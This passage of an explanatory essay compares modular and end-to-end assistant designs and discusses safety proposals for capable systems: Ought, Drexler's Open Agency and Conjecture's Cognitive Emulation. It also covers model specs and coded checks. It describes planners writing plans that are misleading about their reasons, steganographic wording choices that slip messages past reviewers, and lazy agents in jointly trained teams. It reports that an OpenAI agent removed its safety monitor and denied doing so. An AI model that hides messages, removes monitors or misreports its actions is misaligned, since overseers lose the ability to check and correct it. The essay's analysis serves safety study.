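Even that conclusion is uncertain. When Apple changed the architecture, it also switched to new models built with Google, and it had put Rockwell in charge of Siri the year before. It has published no test comparing the two architectures with the same models. Federighi and Rockwell were also explaining an embarrassing delay, which gave them a reason to emphasise technical causes.

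An early review suggests that the parts around the models matter a great deal. In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, Viticci (2026) found Siri's models worse than those of its competitors, but called the assistant "a breath of fresh air" because it comes with the device, has access to the user's personal information and can act inside the apps people already use. This is one person's judgement, but it is consistent with Siri's advantage being its connections to data and tools. According to Stuff, Rockwell said that Siri mainly responds to requests for now, but that Apple could extend its architecture so that it works more independently.

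### Building and maintaining each design

*Converse* (2022) explains that adding a task to most pipelines required new labelled data, training time and computing power, so that the understanding part could recognise the new intent and its details. Language models have removed most of these requirements. In both designs, a developer can now describe a new task in words or write a flow for it, without training anything.

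The interfaces between parts still need maintenance, and some of that work falls on outside developers. In June 2026, Tech Times' *WWDC 2026* (2026) reported that Apple was retiring SiriKit, its older system for connecting apps to Siri, and giving developers two to three years to move to its replacement, App Intents. Every app that relied on SiriKit needs new code, even if its functions haven't changed. An end-to-end model would avoid similar changes between its internal steps, but it would still need a defined way to call outside functions, so it wouldn't spare app developers this work.

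X-Talk shows that a modular design saves effort on changes its developers expected but can add effort to others. A developer can replace one recogniser with another without changing the rest of the system, as long as both accept and return data in the agreed format. Adding a new type of part takes more work, because the developer has to define its interface, write a manager that exchanges messages with the other parts, and register it with the service.

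A company that uses an end-to-end model has fewer interfaces to maintain but less freedom to change one ability at a time. Liu and colleagues describe the cost of training end-to-end speech models as prohibitive. Most companies would rent such a model, so the provider would bear that cost, but they would have to accept the model's strengths and weaknesses together. If a new version recognises accented speech better but follows the refund policy less reliably, the airline can't take the improvement without the decline. With a cascade, it could upgrade only the recogniser.

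Both designs need full retesting after a change. A single model's instructions can interact, so a new sentence about baggage might affect cancellations, and the developer should rerun all the tests. With a modular assistant, the developer can test the changed part first, which is quicker and helps to locate a fault. But the 2020 comparison found that an assistant could be worse overall even when one of its parts scored better, so the developer still has to rerun the tests of the whole system. Researchers seldom assess designs over a system's whole life, so there is little evidence that either design saves much work.

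How quickly hand-built structure becomes outdated depends on why the developer added it. Some of it compensates for a model's weaknesses, such as a rule that guesses which request to handle first. A better model may not need that rule and may do worse because of it, as several did with the banking state machine. Other structure implements company policy, such as the airline's insurance rule, which needs rewriting only when the airline changes its policy. Keeping the two kinds in separate files would let a developer test whether the workarounds still help each time the model changes, without touching the policy rules.

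## Whether the argument holds for highly capable models

An airline can check most of what its assistant does against a booking record. Some AI safety researchers also recommend separate parts for far more capable systems, which might plan a factory or carry out research that people can't easily judge. Three proposals from 2022 and 2023 argue for this, and each gives a different explanation of how dividing the work would make a system safer.

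### Three proposals for stronger systems

Ought (2022), a research organisation building an AI research assistant called Elicit, wanted people to supervise a system's process and not only its results. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, such a system would search for studies, keep only the randomised trials with a low enough risk of bias, and summarise them. A person can check each step without knowing whether the supplements work. Ought compared this to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it.

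Ought expects the method to work for questions whose answers take decades to appear, such as how a policy will turn out. It also expects the method to be safer, because training on final results rewards a system for anything that raises its score, including deceiving the people who measure it. One reader replied that people have limited time for supervision and might do better to spend it on defining good results more carefully.

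Eric Drexler's proposal, *The Open Agency Model*, separates proposing, judging and acting. Some models generate a variety of plans, others criticise them and help people choose, and further agents carry out the chosen plan within a schedule and a budget. Drexler contrasts this with a single agent that has its own goal, plans privately and acts. In an open agency, the planning models receive each goal as a prompt that people can change, and write out their plans for others to examine. Drexler claims that this structure makes imperfect safety methods more effective and failures less catastrophic, without assuming that the models are well behaved.

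*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), by the AI company Conjecture, proposes building systems from steps that imitate human reasoning. Conjecture uses the word "Magic" for computation that works without anyone understanding how, and it wants to use as little of this as possible and keep track of where it is. People were still discovering new abilities in GPT-3 long after its release. Conjecture wants developers to know in advance that a system's abilities will stay within a roughly human range, where existing laws and institutions have some chance of working. It acknowledges that a malicious or negligent user could still cause harm.

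Some later assistants resemble these designs on a small scale. In NOD, one agent proposes a write action and another reviews it, much as in Drexler's model. The coded flows at Rasa and Alibaba use language models for limited steps. Conjecture later described training models for specific, predictable tasks and using them to automate real workflows. Drexler has since argued that language models can readily fill the different roles. But developers already knew the correct procedure for most of the tasks these assistants handle, so their success is weak evidence about work that people don't know how to do.

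Readers of *Cognitive Emulation* complained that it gave no concrete method, and several doubted that such a system could keep up with end-to-end models. Conjecture accepts that its route is slower, and notes that the chess program Deep Blue, which needed a lot of specialised human work, was far weaker than the simpler AlphaZero.

### When one part is very capable

Drexler's model describes roles, and an arbitrarily capable AI model could fill any of them. This lets the system tackle hard problems, but people may understand the system no better than they understand its strongest model. Designing the factory, for example, may require a strong planner, and people would still have to find out whether that planner is doing what they intended.

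Choosing among several plans gives people less influence than it may seem. A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* pointed out how little information a choice contains. Picking one of $N$ plans conveys at most

$$I = \log_2 N$$

bits about what the person wants. That is 4 bits for 16 plans and about 32 bits for four billion. A plan of only one kilobyte can contain about 8,000 bits, so the planner determines nearly all of the detail. The commenter suggested giving feedback over many rounds, because even one bit per comparison adds up.

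The calculation may overstate the problem, because many details of a factory don't matter and rejecting a single dangerous step is useful. Reviewers can also write objections, which convey more than a choice alone. But they have to recognise the dangerous step first, and that gets harder the more the planner's knowledge exceeds theirs.

Time and budget limits don't depend on understanding the planner. Another commenter objected that developers could impose the same limits on a single agent. If so, that part of the safety comes from the limits and not from dividing the work.

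### What a readable plan can leave out

Drexler argues that plans have to be readable because other parts must carry them out, and that people can reject a poorly explained plan. But a plan can be clear about what to do and misleading about why. Suppose the airline asks a planner to reduce the cost of refunds, and it recommends a shorter booking page. The plan describes this as a simplification, but the planner chose it because fewer customers will notice the insurance option, so fewer will later qualify to cancel. A reviewer could approve every step without discovering this. One commenter argued that any design, divided or not, therefore needs researchers to examine the model's internal activity while it writes a plan.

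Ordinary text can also carry information that a person wouldn't notice. If a plan has 30 places where two wordings would sound equally natural, the choices can distinguish $2^{30}$ messages, or about a billion, without changing what the plan means to a human reader. This only shows what is possible, but it could happen without any intention to hide something. When developers train two models for a joint result, the second could learn to respond to habits in the first one's wording that people overlook.

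A narrow interface reduces this risk. A critic that can return only "approve", "revise", "reject" or "ask a person" conveys at most 2 bits each time. But a narrow interface also loses detail. For example, the bug-fixing assistant fixed about a third fewer bugs when its planner received only restricted data. Verdicts, amounts and permissions fit into a narrow interface, but a factory design does not, so someone still has to deal with free text where the most capable part does its work.

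### Training the parts together

Separate parts can also stop doing their assigned jobs during training. Ought's example is MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level. It has one network that represents the position, one that predicts how a move changes it, and one that evaluates the position and suggests moves. Its developers trained all three together to win, so the second network's output only has to be useful to the other networks and needn't correspond to anything a player would recognise, even though that network looks like a model of the game. Ought writes that end-to-end training "messes with the meaning of the components", and expects constant pressure to use such training because it can almost always improve the overall score.

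Researchers had already met this problem in systems that answer questions about images. *Neural Module Networks* (2015) describes systems assembled from small networks, or modules, with names such as `detect[cat]`. It warns that the names are only a convenience, because each module learns what to do from training on the final answers and isn't programmed to do what its name says. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020) points out that if a module doesn't do the job in its name, the list of steps no longer explains the answer. It proposes checking whether each module's output is what a person would expect from that step.

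According to *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021), a review of this research, one module ended up preparing data for the others instead of doing its own job. Researchers could keep modules closer to their roles by restricting the modules' design, which made them less capable, or by supervising their outputs, which required more labelled data.

Teams of language models raise a similar difficulty when developers reward every agent for the team's result. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) considers a Thinker that proposes reasoning and a Solver that writes the answer. With a shared reward, both receive the team's score $R$. The paper's alternative bases agent $i$'s credit on the difference its contribution made:

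$$c_i = R - R_{-i}$$

Here $R_{-i}$ is the score the team would have got without that contribution. If the Solver would have been right anyway, the Thinker's credit is $1 - 1 = 0$, although a shared reward would give it 1. If the Thinker's contribution turns a right answer from the Solver into a wrong one, the Thinker's credit is $0 - 1 = -1$.

Without a correction like this, an agent can stop contributing. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) identifies "lazy agents" in jointly trained teams and traces them to how a common training method calculates what to reinforce. Its remedy includes measuring how much each agent influences the others. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, warns of a related problem: when a single model learns to be both planner and worker, one role may come to dominate.

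But joint training can also make roles more distinct. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) compares ways of training two small agents for a planning task, one to use tools and one to write code. Training them separately raised their individual scores from 5% to 11% and 14.5%, but they scored only 16% together. Training them as a team raised the score to 96%. When the researchers swapped the trained agents' roles, the score fell to 6%, so each had learned a different job.

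This is good evidence that joint training can produce specialists. But the swap doesn't test whether each agent does the job in its description or whether its messages mean what they appear to mean, and an operator needs to know both to explain the team's behaviour. For example, an agent could be essential to the team because its partner has learned to interpret its mistakes.

Giving each role its own weights seems to help with specialisation. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) trained one agent to search and another to write answers. Sharing weights between them worked slightly better at first, but separate weights did better as training continued, probably because the two jobs interfered less. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), by contrast, the agents learn their roles and hierarchy from one collective training signal, so the developer can't say beforehand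 which agent will make which decision.

Training each part separately on its own task avoids these problems, but the gap between 16% and 96% suggests that it can greatly reduce performance. A developer could instead train the working parts together but exclude the checking parts from that training. Strict review usually reduced the number of tasks NOD completed, so training its Director on task completion would probably have made it more lenient. A coded gate doesn't change during training, and the developer can test a separately trained reviewer on labelled examples before using it to review the team's proposals.

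### Roles separated only by instructions

An open agency could use one model for every role, but an instruction alone doesn't keep the roles separate, as with the airline's lookup agent. Relying on instructions is riskier with more capable models, because they can find ways around a restriction that the developer didn't think to forbid.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes a new rule in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Under this rule, a model should not get around restrictions by delegating a task or acting indirectly. Enforced access rights give the same protection even when a model breaks the rule. The checks themselves also need protecting, so an agent should not have access that lets it remove its monitor, whatever its instructions. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core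 values*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

Access rights work best when harm requires a particular action, such as a payment or a cancellation. They help much less when the harm comes from advice. A planner with no tools can still produce a dangerous factory design, and people may build it.

### Rules that the model learns

A rival approach puts the rules into the model's training. Its supporters argue that nobody can write a rule for every situation, so a capable model should understand what the rules are for. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI says that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment where their instructions don't cover the case. It wants them to remain faithful to human intent and oversight as they use that judgment. The updated spec organises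 its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

Suppose a storm is approaching Denver, and the airline will probably cancel Friday's flight. The customer has no insurance, so the assistant can't cancel the ticket today. An assistant that only applies the rule will refuse and end the conversation. One that understands what the customer wants could also explain that the policy will allow a cancellation if the airline cancels the flight, and suggest waiting, even if the developer hadn't foreseen this situation.

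A model can also rely too much on its own judgment. The Spec's text, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns against both literal obedience and a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. It says the model should raise information the person may have overlooked, such as that they might regret sending an angry email, and then leave the decision to them. The same approach applies to instructions from developers. An assistant that judges the insurance rule to be unfair should therefore tell the airline rather than make an exception on its own.

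Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for Anthropic's models in *Claude's Constitution*. They accept that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and make a model harder to manipulate, but they generally prefer judgment because rules can produce bad results in cases their writers didn't anticipate. They also think that narrow training can have broad effects. A model trained to recommend professional help even when that doesn't serve the person may learn more generally to protect itself at the expense of the people it is helping.

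Neither company relies on judgment alone. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* keeps some absolute prohibitions, such as never giving significant help with a bioweapons attack. The Model Spec also has firm limits. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) argues that greater intelligence won't make written rules unnecessary, because intelligence doesn't settle which values should take priority when they conflict. People also need a public text that they can dispute and revise.

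A rule a model has learned is still only a tendency. OpenAI gives four reasons why its models depart from the Spec. Training can lag behind a new version of the Spec, it can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, it can't cover every situation, and a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. In OpenAI's own tests against an earlier version of the Spec, the later GPT-5 models complied in roughly 85% to 90% of cases. The tests covered only text conversations, so an airline can't use them to estimate how often a model would make a forbidden cancellation. OpenAI is trying new training methods to teach the five values but hasn't published the results yet.

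### Combining judgment with outside checks

Learned judgment and coded checks tend to fail in different situations. A model may misapply a rule it can state correctly, perhaps because a customer is persuasive or words the request unusually, and its developer can't list these failures in advance. A coded check fails where its rules or records are wrong or incomplete. Its developer can correct a faulty rule by editing a few lines of code, while changing a model's training may affect its other behaviour.

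Because of this difference, using both can be much safer than using either alone. Let $m$ be the share of cases in which the model attempts something harmful, and $g$ the share in which the gate would fail to stop it. If the failures are independent, harm occurs in a share $mg$ of cases. With $m = 5\%$ and $g = 10\%$, that is 0.5%. But if the model's mistakes all fall where the gate has no working rule, the gate stops none of them and harm occurs in 5% of cases.

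That second possibility is a serious concern for highly capable systems. A situation that is new to the people who write the rules may also be unlike anything in the model's training. Adding more parts based on the same model doesn't help much, since they are likely to misjudge the same situations. It is still safer to block any action the rules don't cover and ask a person, but this assumes that the person can judge the case.

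Askell and colleagues suggest that firm rules are worth their drawbacks when errors are severe, when a model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or when flexibility would invite manipulation. The Denver cancellation meets the last condition, because a customer can gain the price of a ticket by lying. The airline should therefore leave the insurance check to code. If the customer insists that an airport agent sold the insurance and forgot to record it, the code will still refuse the request, perhaps wrongly. The model can recognise that the story is plausible, ask for a receipt and pass the case to someone with authority to correct the booking record.
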